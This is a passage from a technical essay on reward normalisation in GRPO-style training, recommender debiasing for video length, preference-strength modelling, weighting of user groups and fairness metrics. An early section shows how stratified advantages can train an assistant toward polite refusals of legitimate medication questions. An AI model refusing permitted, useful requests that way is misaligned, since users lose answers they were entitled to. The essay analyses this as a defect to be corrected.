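| Adequate answer | 0.6 | −1 | +0.45 |
| Good answer | 0.8 | +1 | +1.34 |

The stratified advantages reinforce the polite refusal and discourage the adequate answer, even though the answer earned the higher reward. A user who needed to know whether two medicines are safe to take together would get a polite refusal instead of an answer.

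### What the model stops learning

A little calculus shows what has gone missing. Let p be the chance that a response falls in a given stratum, and μ the average reward in that stratum. The overall average reward is the sum of p × μ over all strata. Training changes the model's parameters, which changes both p and μ. If ∇ (the gradient) stands for the direction of change that raises a quantity fastest, the product rule gives:

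∇(average reward) = Σ p∇μ + Σ μ∇p

The sum Σ p∇μ improves the responses of each kind. The sum Σ μ∇p makes the model produce the better kinds more often. Zhu and colleagues prove that their stratified method, with unlimited data, instead follows:

Σ (p/σ)∇μ

Here σ is the standard deviation of rewards in the stratum, and the formula leaves out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The term μ∇p has disappeared, for the following reason:

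1. The probability of a response is the probability of its stratum multiplied by the probability of that response within the stratum.
2. Training adjusts the logarithm of this probability, which is the sum of a stratum part and a within-stratum part, in proportion to the response's advantage.
3. The stratum part is identical for every response in the stratum, so the average push on it is proportional to the stratum's average advantage.
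4. That average is always zero, because the method has subtracted the stratum's own mean.

In the refusal example, suppose the model gives all four responses equally often. Shifting one percentage point of probability from refusals to answers would raise the average reward by 0.004, while shifting one point from the adequate answer to the good one would raise it by only 0.002. The stratified method trains only for the smaller gain. If each response's probability could change freely, training would end with the polite refusal half the time and the good answer half the time, for an average reward of 0.6. Training on the pooled advantages would end with the good answer every time, for an average of 0.8. In a real model all responses share the same parameters, so the refusal rate might drift up or down, but the training signal wouldn't favor either direction.

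Zhu and colleagues call the discarded offset "cross-stratum bias" and prove that removing it makes the advantages less variable whenever the strata have different means. In the refusal example, the variance of the rewards around their baseline falls from 0.05 to 0.01. But the 0.04 that was removed comes from the difference between refusing and answering. If the goal is the highest average reward, the pooled comparison points in the right direction on average, and the stratified one introduces a bias.

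None of this applies when the prompt alone determines the stratum. The model can't change how many users ask about insulin, so ∇p is zero and stratifying loses nothing. But the model does choose how many searches to run. That makes the number of searches a mediator, in the terms used for the medication logs, and the usual rule is not to stratify by mediators.

### Why discarding the difference can still help

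The reason to break that rule is that a model may at first be bad at a useful strategy. If its early attempts at searching three times go badly, a pooled comparison discourages even the promising ones, and the model stops searching three times. Comparing those attempts only with each other lets the model improve at the strategy before it is compared with others. The pooled comparison correctly reflects the strategy's current average reward but can miss how much the strategy could improve.

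Zhu and colleagues tested this on two versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, a base version and an instruct version, which had already learned to follow instructions. A response earned a reward of 1 if its answer exactly matched the reference and 0 otherwise. They compared ordinary GRPO, full stratification, and a blend of the two. The table gives accuracy in per cent on seven question-answering tests, three of which need a single fact and four of which need several:

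| Model and questions | Ordinary GRPO | Stratified | Blended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, all seven tests | 33.3 | 36.7 | 41.6 |
| Base, single fact | 50.1 | 48.0 | 50.1 |
| Base, several facts | 20.8 | 28.2 | 35.3 |
| Instruct, all seven tests | 29.2 | 39.9 | 40.5 |
| Instruct, single fact | 41.0 | 48.9 | 49.9 |
| Instruct, several facts | 20.3 | 33.2 | 33.5 |

The gains on questions that need several facts are large. Ordinary GRPO left the base model at about one search per question, while the blended method settled at about 2.5. This fits the argument about exploration. The results for the instruct model are harder to interpret because ordinary GRPO's training collapsed on it, so almost any stable method would have done better.

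On the base model, full stratification reduced accuracy on single-fact questions by about 2 points. A model that gets no signal about how often to search might well do worse on questions that need only one search, but a difference this small could also be noise.

### Blending the two signals

The blended method gives each response a weighted average of its two advantages:

blended advantage = α × stratified advantage + (1 − α) × pooled advantage

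Zhu and colleagues set α to 0.6 for the base model and 0.8 for the instruct model. They say the pooled part adds stability. With only eight responses to a prompt, some strata contain just one or two, and the average of so few rewards is a poor baseline.

That is a real problem, but blending also does something else. Suppose that five of the eight responses searched once and one of these was correct, two searched twice and both were correct, and one searched three times and was correct:

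| Response | Number | Stratified | Pooled | Blended (α = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search, correct | 1 | +2.0 | +1 | +1.6 |
| One search, wrong | 4 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.7 |
| Two searches, correct | 2 | 0 | +1 | +0.4 |
| Three searches, correct | 1 | 0 | +1 | +0.4 |

Full stratification provides no training signal from the three responses that searched more than once, because each matches its stratum's mean. It most strongly reinforces the one response that succeeded with a single search. Blending gives the longer searches some credit, all of it from the difference between strata.

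Blending may have worked because it stabilized the estimates from small strata, because it restored the missing μ∇p term, or both. The published comparison can't distinguish these explanations, but an experiment with more responses per prompt could. If small strata are the whole problem, the advantage of blending should shrink as the number of responses rises from 8 to, say, 64. If the missing term matters, some of the advantage should remain.

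Even a small pooled share can eventually correct the refusal problem. At first, with α at 0.6, the polite refusal still gets an advantage of 0.42 and the adequate answer gets −0.42. Once the model has learned to give only the polite refusal and the good answer, the stratified advantages are zero, leaving only the pooled part, which discourages the refusal and encourages the good answer. A higher α slows this correction, but only an α of exactly 1 prevents it.

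Another way to make statistics for small strata more stable is to base them on more data. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) groups users instead of responses, and compares each reward with the mean and standard deviation of all earlier rewards in that user's cluster. *From Correctness to Preference* (2026) gives a theoretical case for separating users, because a pooled baseline and standard deviation are both wrong for anyone whose preferences differ from the overall mix.

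Wang and colleagues tested four methods on predicting which film a user would watch next:

| Method | Accuracy | Gap between best- and worst-served clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| Stratified within each training batch | 73.7% | 11.2 points |
| Variational preference learning | 75.3% | 23.2 points |
| Stratified over the whole training history | 75.7% | 11.3 points |

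Only the full-history version beat ordinary GRPO by more than chance could easily explain. Wang and colleagues blame the batch version's weaker result on too few examples from rare clusters, which supports the small-sample explanation. The improvement also depended on meaningful clusters, since randomly assigned ones brought none. Variational preference learning, which infers each user's tastes as hidden variables, had nearly the best average but twice the gap between clusters.

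User clusters don't raise the problem of refusals, because the model can't turn one user into another. But the level of each cluster's rewards still matters to the people in it. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a majority cluster has an average reward of 0.8 and a minority cluster 0.3. After normalisation, a response that earns 0.3 from a minority user counts as average, so normalisation hides the gap between the clusters, as it did for the hesitant writers. Wang and colleagues recommend measuring results separately for each group, and letting users see their assigned group, change it or opt out.

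### How dividing by the standard deviation changes the weights

The stratified method also divides each stratum's contribution by σ. A stratum whose rewards vary little therefore counts for more than its share of the data. If rewards are 1 for right and 0 for wrong, σ depends only on the success rate:

| Success rate | σ | Weight of an improvement, relative to a 50% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.0 |
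| 20% or 80% | 0.40 | 1.25 |
| 5% or 95% | 0.22 | 2.3 |
| 1% or 99% | 0.10 | 5.0 |

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) criticised ordinary GRPO for the same thing, with each prompt as a stratum. They call it a difficulty bias, because questions that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong receive extra weight. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO, subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. It also removes a separate division by response length. In their tests, it kept the model's accuracy and made its wrong answers much shorter. The shorter answers probably come from the length change, so this is weak evidence about the effect of dividing by the standard deviation.

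*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* shows how the division changes the training goal. With very large groups, GRPO maximises the average of 2 × arcsin(√p) instead of the average success rate p. This curve is steepest near 0 and 1. On a dataset of 215,608 maths problems, the division raised the share of the training signal that came from very easy and very hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%.

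This could help people with hard questions. In a simulated training run in the same paper, GRPO improved the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. But the formula gives the same extra weight to questions the model already answers correctly 95% of the time, so it doesn't specifically favor the worst-off. Small groups also weaken the effect. With eight responses and a 5% success rate, about two-thirds of groups contain no correct answer, and the model learns nothing from them. Accounting for these groups reduces the extra weight from 2.3 to about 1.3.

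With graded scores, the weights can differ even more. Suppose the two answers to a routine medication question score 7.9 and 8.1, and the two answers to a complicated one score 3 and 7. The standard deviations are 0.1 and 2, so a one-point improvement to the routine answers counts 20 times as much as a one-point improvement to the complicated ones. Yet users would barely notice the difference between the two routine answers.

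How much does the division matter in practice? Several small studies suggest not much, at least for average accuracy:

- *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on school maths for 80 steps. Accuracy was 52.6% with ordinary GRPO, and 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs with the Dr. GRPO changes, which is within the variation between runs.
- *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) found that different ways of normalising gave the same results in a run with a 7-billion-parameter model. The estimated weights of the prompts that taught the model anything differed by a factor of at most 1.5.
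- *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes a cost of dropping the division, which is that the training signal becomes noisier.

These results give developers little reason to worry about their benchmark scores, but they are less reassuring about preference data, where the spread of scores may reflect how much is at stake for the user. An engineer who divides by the standard deviation to stabilise training also sets how much weight each stratum gets, and a company could instead choose those weights deliberately.

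### Ranking videos of similar length, then restoring the seconds

One video recommendation system ranks within strata and then restores the differences between them. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, ranks videos by how long it predicts a user will watch them. People spend more seconds on long videos, even ones they only half like. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (Zhan, Pei and colleagues, 2022) reports that the app showed long videos more and more over 11 months as a result, and that a model trained on its logs would reinforce the trend.

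They treat a video's length as a confounder with two effects. Length affects which videos the app shows, which they want to remove. It also affects how long people watch, which they want to keep because it is real. Their method, D2Q, works as follows:

1. Divide the training data into groups of equal size by video length.
2. Convert each watch time into a percentile within its group. A viewing gets 80% if it lasted longer than 80% of viewings of similarly long videos.
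3. Train one model to predict this percentile from the user and the video.
4. Convert the predicted percentile back into seconds, using the watch times in the video's group.

Suppose the model predicts that a user's watch time will be at the 80th percentile for a 15-second clip and the 50th for a three-minute video. If those percentiles correspond to 14 and 40 seconds, D2Q ranks the three-minute video first. The groups affect how the model learns what people like, but D2Q still ranks videos by predicted seconds watched.

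Zhan and colleagues varied the number of groups, using 1.2 billion viewings for training. They measured how often the model put two videos shown to the same user in the correct order of watch time. An extended version of D2Q adds a separate adjustment for length inside the model, which makes no difference with a single group:

| Groups | D2Q | Extended D2Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| 10 | 65.8% | 66.0% |
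| 20 | 66.5% | 66.8% |
| 30 | 66.6% | 66.9% |
| 50 | 66.2% | 66.4% |
| 100 | 66.1% | 66.4% |

Accuracy peaked at 30 groups, though 20 did almost as well. A model that predicted seconds directly scored 63.8%. Switching to percentiles, with all videos in one group, gained 1.8 points, and dividing the videos into 30 groups added another 1.0 to 1.3.

Zhan and colleagues attribute the decline beyond 30 groups to smaller samples, which make each group's distribution of watch times less accurate. This explanation doesn't fit the numbers well, because even with 100 groups, each has about 12 million viewings, enough to locate a percentile to within a few hundredths of a point. Something else probably contributed, such as the difficulty of training one model to predict 100 differently defined percentiles.

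In a 24-hour live test, Kuaishou gave the extended version with 30 groups to 5% of its users, more than 15 million people. They spent 0.746% more time watching than users whose app predicted seconds directly. Zhan and colleagues report that a typical improvement at the company is about 0.1%. Likes, follows, shares and comments didn't change significantly, and the company adopted the method.

The causal analysis covers how to predict watch time and is based on the assumption that more watch time is better. Under that assumption, a viewer who learns how to fix a tap in 14 seconds counts for less than one who spends 40 seconds on a video before giving up. The company could have stopped at step 3 and ranked videos by percentile, which would have put the clip first. Converting the percentiles back to seconds was a decision about what the app is for, and a 24-hour test of watch time can't show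 whether users were glad of that decision.

### Later work on video length

Zheng, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *DVR*, made the opposite choice. Their measure, watch-time gain, compares a viewing only with viewings of similarly long videos:

watch-time gain = (watch time − group's mean watch time) / group's standard deviation

This is the same calculation as a stratified advantage, and the result is never converted back to seconds. Zheng and colleagues write that a short video with a gain of 1 is "definitely better" than a long one with a gain of 0.5. They were also concerned about fairness to the people who make videos, which Kuaishou's measure of success left out. When they divided the video makers on WeChat Channels into two halves by average video length, they found that a standard recommender gave the half with longer videos over 80% of the recommendations. Whether to discard the difference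 in watch time therefore affects which video makers get an audience, as well as what viewers see.

But the difference isn't all bias, because finishing a two-minute video takes more interest than finishing a ten-second one. *Counteracting Duration Bias in Video Recommendation via Counterfactual Watch Time* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) looked at viewings in which people watched to the end. Methods that compare videos only with others of similar length treat these viewings as equally strong signs of interest. In data from Kuaishou and WeChat, however, users who finished longer videos were more likely to like or forward them.

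Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a ceiling on watch time. A fascinated viewer and a mildly interested one both watch a 30-second video for 30 seconds, because it ends there. Their method estimates how long each would have watched if the video had kept going, and infers interest from that. The likes and forwards are good evidence against "definitely better", but they don't show that seconds are the right unit. The method also depends on assumptions about viewers, such as that they stop watching exactly when another second is no longer worth their time.

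*DADF* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a more recent paper from Kuaishou, finds that video length explains less of the prediction error than it seemed to. The model it examined overestimated short viewings and underestimated long ones. The same pattern appeared within each quarter of the videos by length, so the mixture of short and long videos couldn't be the whole cause. Some of this error is unavoidable, because any cautious prediction will be too high for the viewings that turn out shortest. The DADF system uses length only to choose which correction to apply, without assuming that length causes the errors. The methods had changed a great deal in the four years since D2Q, but success was still measured by time spent per device, which DADF increased by 0.649%, 0.235% and 0.199% in three live tests.

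### Ranking how strongly each person feels

A stratum can also consist of one person's comparisons. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses such strata to recover some of the preference strength that pairwise choices leave out. For example, people often choose faster when they feel strongly, so a quick choice may indicate a strong preference.

Some people are faster at everything, so response times are hard to compare between annotators. Suppose a quick annotator takes 2 seconds over one comparison and 4 over another, while a slow one takes 10 and 20. Ranking all four comparisons together by response time would treat both of the quick annotator's preferences as stronger than both of the slow one's. ResponseRank instead ranks each annotator's comparisons separately, so the 2-second choice outranks the 4-second one and the 10-second choice outranks the 20-second one.

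The method then trains a reward model to reproduce these rankings. For each comparison, let s be the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's. If an annotator's comparisons run from strongest to weakest, with gaps s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ, the model gives that order the probability:

P(order) = product over j of e^(sⱼ) / (e^(sⱼ) + … + e^(sₙ) + 1)

The 1 at the end stands for a gap of zero, which every preference should exceed. With a single comparison, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. With two comparisons, the observed order has a probability of 49% if the reward model's gap is 2 for the stronger preference and 1 for the weaker. Swapping the gaps lowers the probability to 22%. Training therefore pushes the model to separate two responses further when the annotator chose quickly.

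Kaufmann and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic data with simulated response times. The method matched the accuracy of an ordinary Bradley–Terry model with 61% to 83% as many comparisons. A version that ignored the strata did only slightly better than the ordinary model. However, the simulated annotators all shared the same underlying preferences and differed only in speed. Differences between them were noise by design, so the test couldn't reveal any harm from discarding those differences.

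The results on real data were mixed. MultiPref is a dataset of language-model responses that 227 crowd workers compared, with four judgments of each pair. Kaufmann and colleagues tried three signals of strength and tested the resulting reward models on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2:

- Response time, ranked within each annotator, did poorly. The workers also had to explain their choices and fill in other ratings, which may have obscured how long they took to decide.
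- Stated strength, meaning whether the worker called the preference slight or clear, was also ranked within each annotator. It improved the score by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance.
- Agreement among the four workers improved the score by 3.0 points, and matched the ordinary model with about 30% fewer pairs.

The one clear success didn't use strata or measure how strongly anyone felt. If four workers slightly prefer the same response, that counts as a strong preference, while if three slightly prefer it and one strongly objects, that counts as a weaker one. Agreement may still be useful for training, since pairs everyone agrees on probably contain fewer mistakes. But it wouldn't help the minority of medication users who need brief answers, because it gives their disagreement the same weight no matter how much a wrong answer would harm them.

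### When some people care more than others

Ranking preference strength separately for each annotator also ignores the possibility that one annotator cares more than another. Suppose a person who takes warfarin compares 20 pairs of answers about painkillers and calls every preference clear. A healthy person compares the same pairs and calls every preference slight. Strength doesn't vary within either set of labels, so ResponseRank has nothing to rank and treats all 40 judgments as preferences of unknown strength. It therefore loses the information that these answers matter more to the person who takes warfarin.

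Economists call this problem the interpersonal comparison of utility. It remains when the company collects ratings instead of labels. Suppose one user rates the brief answer 9 and the detailed one 1, while another rates them 5 and 6. If the company averages the ratings, the brief answer wins by 3.5 points because the first user's gap is eight times as large. If it first divides each user's ratings by their own typical gap, the answers tie. This is the same operation as dividing rewards by a stratum's standard deviation, and it likewise gives everyone equal influence, however much they have at stake.

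There are still good reasons to give everyone equal influence. Some people use the ends of every scale while others never go above 7, and these habits also vary between cultures. Raw ratings therefore favour people who exaggerate or are simply emphatic, and emphatic people aren't necessarily those with the greatest needs. Equal influence is also easy to explain and hard to manipulate. It is a reasonable default for matters of taste, where a person who loves bullet points has no obvious claim to outweigh one who mildly dislikes them, but a poor default for warnings about bleeding, which some people need far more than others.

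The company could recover part of the missing comparison by showing every annotator the same few reference pairs. If the quick annotator averages 3 seconds on these and the slow one 15, the slow one generally takes five times as long. Dividing by these averages turns the quick annotator's 2 and 4 seconds into 0.67 and 1.33, and the slow one's 10 and 20 seconds into the same figures, so there would be no sign that either cares more. If the quick annotator had taken 1 second on a question about drug interactions, the adjusted figure would be 0.33, which would suggest an unusually strong preference. The same calibration could work for ratings.

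The adjustment depends on finding reference pairs that matter equally to everyone. Two ways of wording the dose of a vitamin tablet might work, but two answers about ibuprofen would not, because an annotator who takes warfarin would also care more about that choice than other annotators would. The adjustment would then remove the difference that the company was trying to measure.

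## Weighting the groups and testing fairness across them

Suppose the medication company manages to measure, on a single scale from 0 to 1, how well each response serves each user group. It still has to combine the groups' results before it can prefer one response to another. A stratum weight is how much one group, or stratum, counts in the combined result. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation sets these weights by accident, but a company can also choose them.

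### One set of results, three winners

The company has three possible answers to a common question, X, Y and Z, and three user groups. The welfare figures are invented:

| | Share of users | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy users | 70% | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Long-term patients | 20% | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Struggling readers | 10% | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Average, groups weighted by size | | **0.74** | 0.71 | 0.60 |
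| Average, groups weighted equally | | 0.50 | **0.67** | 0.60 |
| Worst-off group | | 0.1 | 0.4 | **0.6** |

Weighting by size picks X, equal weights pick Y, and protecting the worst-off group picks Z.

The case for weighting groups by size is that every person counts once. Someone who knew each group's share but not which group they were in, and who cared only about their own expected welfare, would choose X. But X is nearly useless to struggling readers, and the shares come from the company's own logs. If badly served people leave, their group's weight falls, and the next round of data favours X even more.

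Equal weights make sense when the logs reflect who signed up and not who needs the service. They also keep one large group from deciding every question. But the result depends on how someone drew the groups. If clustering software splits the healthy users into four similar clusters, there are six groups instead of three, and X beats Y by 0.70 to 0.68. Equal weights also reduce precision. With 1,000 comparisons divided in proportion to the groups' sizes, the equally weighted average is only as precise as a simple average of about 550, because a third of its weight falls on 100 struggling readers.

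Protecting the worst-off avoids the first of these problems, since splitting a group into identical parts doesn't change the minimum. It also matches a common view that in medicine, nobody should get an answer they can't use. But under this rule, even the smallest gain for the worst-off group justifies any loss to the others. An answer worth 0.41 to everyone would beat Y, which is worth 0.7, 0.9 and 0.4. The rule is also sensitive to noise, because the worst-off group is often small, with few comparisons.

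A company doesn't have to choose one of the extremes. It could weight by size but count each struggling reader several times. X wins if they count less than twice, Y if they count between 2 and 6.5 times, and Z if they count more than that. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, propose a family of rules that does something similar without singling out a group:

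score = (1/α) × log(average over users of e^(α × welfare))

As α approaches 0, the score becomes the ordinary average. As α falls towards minus infinity, it becomes the welfare of the worst-off user. For the three answers it gives:

| α | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0.74** | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| −3 | 0.60 | **0.68** | 0.60 |
| −20 | 0.22 | 0.51 | **0.60** |

X wins for any α above about −1, and Z wins for any α below about −10. Park and colleagues derive this family of formulas from axioms. For example, one axiom is that everyone's welfare counts in the same way, and another is that people who are indifferent between two responses don't affect the choice between them. The axioms rule out many formulas but don't determine α, so someone still has to decide how much weight to give the worst-off.

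Ordinary preference data doesn't contain the figures these rules need. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one response is worth 2 to everybody and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but a rule that multiplies people's utilities ranks the first higher, by 4 to 3 if there are two people. One comparison per person can't distinguish indifference from firm disagreement, so it can't show which response such a rule should rank higher. Two comparisons per person are enough under fairly mild conditions. A company that wants to protect minorities should therefore record which comparisons came from the same person, even if it never learns who that person is.

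### Training for the worst-off group

Some training methods build in the worst-off rule. MaxMin-RLHF, from 2024, combines several reward models on what Park and colleagues call the egalitarian principle. Group Robust Preference Optimization, also from 2024, trains one policy that receives the user's group as an input, and gives more weight to whichever group currently has the largest training loss. (It shares the abbreviation GRPO with the unrelated method described earlier.)

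Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that minimising the largest loss can leave groups with smaller losses far from their own best results. Suppose the members of one group choose almost at random. With the usual logarithmic penalty, their loss can't fall below 0.69 under any policy. A second group has firm preferences and a loss of 0.60, which better training could halve. Because the method targets only the largest loss, it directs training at the first group, which it can't help, and not at the second.

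### Two systems that set weights on purpose

*STAGE* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that balances 15 qualities of answers, including accuracy, helpfulness, creativity and ethical compliance. An automatic scorer marked which qualities each candidate query could test. The team then drew a stratified sample of 20,000 queries to cover all 15 qualities more evenly than the original pool did.

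During training, STAGE also gives extra weight to the qualities a response does badly on. If r is a response's score on one quality, from 0 to 1, the weight is proportional to e^(1 − r). If a response scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for accuracy, accuracy gets 65% of the weight. No quality can count more than about 2.7 times as much as another, so the protection for the weakest is mild. Applying the same weighting to the three user groups above would give X a score of 0.40, Y 0.62 and Z 0.60, so Y would be chosen.

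STAGE raised a small model's average over 16 benchmark columns from 32.8 to 44.8. That is weak evidence for the balancing, for three reasons:

- The main idea of STAGE is to introduce the qualities one at a time, and Tong and colleagues didn't test the balanced sample separately.
- A version with only the adaptive weights averaged 38.1, slightly less than the 39.3 from ordinary training on all the qualities at once.
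- Two columns from one benchmark, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests, supplied 57% of the total gain. The headline average gives every column equal weight, which is a weighting choice too.

Balancing qualities also doesn't balance people. A dataset can test creativity and accuracy equally often while every query comes from a healthy, fluent user.

DemPO weights the raters instead. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, borrowed the method from citizens' assemblies, whose organisers choose members by lot within quotas. They used PRISM, a public dataset that records raters' demographics along with their preferences, and aimed to match the adult population of the United States. It worked as follows:

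1. They set quotas for seven attributes: ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age.
2. They found the largest panel that could meet every quota, which had 145 of the 1,394 raters.
3. An algorithm designed a lottery over all panels that met the quotas. It made the smallest chance of selection as large as possible, so that people in scarce categories weren't left out.
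4. For the "hard panel", they drew one panel and trained only on its members' comparisons.
5. For the "soft panel", they kept all the raters and weighted each by their chance of being drawn.

Both versions gave each rater's comparisons a fixed total weight, so nobody gained influence by rating more. Sana and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each dataset and asked the models 3,000 questions. The questions were based on a 75-clause constitution that a separate panel of about 1,000 Americans had written and voted on. GPT-5.2 ranked the answers.

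| Training data | Raters | Preference pairs | Win rate against the full pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pool, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | – |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 52.0% |
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | 61.8% |

The hard panel also beat a ready-made subset of 230 US raters 57.6% of the time. Sana and colleagues conclude that representative panels bring a model closer to the public's values.

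The gap between the two panels makes this less certain. Sana and colleagues prove that the soft panel's training objective is the hard panel's averaged over every panel the lottery could draw, so the two should do about equally well if representativeness is the cause. But the soft panel barely beat the full pool, and even that small gain may come from giving each rater a fixed total weight. The hard panel's model also went through its pairs about 20 times, and the full pool's model only twice, because every model got the same number of training updates. When Sana and colleagues retrained with fewer updates, the order stayed the same. This counts against repetition as the explanation, but the hard panel's result could still be luck, since only one panel was drawn. The 52.0% is the better estimate of what weighting achieved.

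The panel also matched the United States only nominally. Only 56 of its 145 members were in the US part of the study. Each quota covered a single attribute, so a panel could have the right shares of women and of people over 65 without including any women over 65.

### Equal in every stratum, unequal overall

Choosing weights doesn't settle whether the outcome is fair, and the usual tests can disagree. Suppose the assistant satisfies fluent and hesitant writers equally often on each type of question:

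| | Fluent writers | Hesitant writers |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied, routine questions | 90% | 90% |
| Satisfied, complicated questions | 60% | 60% |
| Share of their questions that are complicated | 20% | 80% |
| Satisfied overall | 84% | 66% |

The assistant shows perfect parity within each stratum but an 18-point gap overall. The mix of questions accounts for the difference, as in Simpson's paradox. The assistant would therefore pass an audit that checks only within strata but fail one that checks only the totals.

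Each has a point. The company treats hesitant writers no worse than others who ask the same question. But the company chose where to spend its effort, and its assistant is worse at the questions hesitant writers mostly ask.

One remedy is to require equal overall satisfaction rates for the two groups. If routine answers stayed the same, complicated answers would have to satisfy 82.5% of hesitant writers but still only 60% of fluent writers, which would replace one disparity with another. Improving complicated answers for everyone is better. The overall gap is 18 percentage points, which is the difference in the groups' shares of complicated questions (60 points) multiplied by the difference in satisfaction between routine and complicated answers (30 points). If complicated answers satisfied 80% of both groups, the gap would shrink to 6 points and nobody would get a worse answer than before.

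### Failures that single attributes hide

Tests of one attribute at a time can miss much worse results. Suppose the assistant's users fall into four equally large cells by age and first language:

| Satisfied users | Native speakers | Other speakers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 65 and over | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The assistant fails everyone in two of the four combinations of age and language, yet auditing by age alone or language alone shows no difference. Michael Kearns and colleagues named this problem "fairness gerrymandering" in a 2018 paper. According to Brodkey and colleagues, that line of work replaced a few coarse demographic groups with large families of overlapping subgroups and sought roughly equal rates across all of them.

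Checking every intersection of attributes separately soon becomes impractical. Ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024 subgroups. If 10,000 users were spread evenly among them, each subgroup would have about ten users, and the margin of error on its satisfaction rate would be about 31 percentage points. At the usual 5% significance level, around 50 subgroups would look unfair by chance. So an auditor must either choose which subgroups matter most and test only those, or accept a test that detects only large failures.

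### Calibration and equal error rates

A third conflict arises when the company makes predictions about people. Suppose it trains a classifier to flag users who need a brief answer. Half the older users need one, but only a fifth of the younger users do. These shares are the groups' base rates. The classifier has the same error rates for both groups. In each, it flags 80% of the users who need a brief answer and mistakenly flags 20% of those who don't.

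| Per 1,000 users | Older | Younger |
|---|---|---|
| Need a brief answer | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 160 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 50% |

A flag is now less likely to be correct for younger users than for older users. Predictions are calibrated across groups if, in each group, 80% of the people who get an 80% prediction need a brief answer. To make 80% of the flags correct for younger users too, while still finding 160 of the 200 who need brief answers, the company would have to cut the wrong flags in that group from 160 to 40. Then 5% of younger users who don't need a brief answer would get one by mistake, compared with 20% of older users who don't need one.

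The conflict follows from a short identity:

correct flags / wrong flags = (people in need / people not in need) × (hit rate / false-alarm rate)

If two groups have the same hit rate and false-alarm rate but different base rates, the share of flags that are correct must differ between them. The only useful exception is a classifier that never flags anyone wrongly. More data won't remove this conflict between fairness measures unless it makes the predictions perfect.

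Which property matters more depends on what happens after someone is flagged. If a pharmacist reviews each flag, calibration lets the pharmacist trust the flags equally across groups. If a flag automatically removes the section on drug interactions, a wrong flag could hurt someone, and an older user who reads well has good reason to object to a wrong-flag rate four times as high.

### Multicalibration

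Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration in 2018. It extends calibration to overlapping subgroups, so it can reveal errors at intersections that testing each group separately would miss. Within every subgroup in a chosen collection, the outcome must occur about as often as predicted at every level of prediction.

A model that predicts a 50% chance of satisfaction for everyone in the four-cell example is calibrated overall, for both age groups and for both language groups. It isn't multicalibrated if the collection of subgroups includes the cells. The standard remedy is to find a subgroup in the collection whose predictions are wrong by more than some tolerance, shift those predictions to match the data, and repeat until no such subgroup remains. Each shift reduces the squared error, so the process must end. Here it ends with predictions of 100% for two cells and 0% for the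 other two.

For preference data, multicalibration is most useful in a reward model or judge model whose scores stand in for users' satisfaction. If the scores are too high for some subgroup, the pipeline will keep choosing responses that this subgroup dislikes. Multicalibration would correct that, but only for subgroups in the collection. It doesn't require the assistant to serve anyone better, since a model passes the test if it correctly predicts that nobody in a cell will be satisfied. Because it is a form of calibration, it also leaves error rates unequal wherever base rates differ.

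### How much welfare a pipeline can lose

Distortion measures how far users' welfare falls short of what it could have been, whereas fairness tests compare groups with each other. Distortion is the welfare of the best possible policy divided by the welfare of the policy learned from comparisons, so 1 is ideal and 2 means half the achievable welfare is lost. A method's distortion is the largest value this ratio can take across all the preferences a population might have.

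Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how large this loss can be. In their model, each user values each response between 0 and 1 and chooses between two responses according to a personal Bradley–Terry model. The constant β sets how reliably those choices follow the user's values. If each user provides a single comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than:

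(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

| β | Chance of preferring a response worth 1 to one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 |
| 4 | 98% | 2.07 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 |

The guarantee gets worse as users make fewer mistakes, because the mistakes carry information about how strong their preferences are. Someone who barely prefers one response will often pick the other, so a close vote suggests a weak preference. When β is large, people choose consistently even if they hardly care, and that information is lost.

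An example shows why no method can do better. Let β be 4, and suppose one response contains a warning that 17% of users need. For them, that response is worth 1 and the others are worth 0. For the remaining 83%, it is worth 0 and each of the others is worth 0.1. Across all users, the minority's strong preferences offset the majority's weak ones, so the response with the warning wins half of its comparisons with any other response. Comparisons between the other responses are also even, so nobody could tell from the data which response has the warning. That response has an average welfare of 0.17, and every other one has 0.083. If there are many responses, a method will almost certainly choose one of the others and lose about half the achievable welfare.

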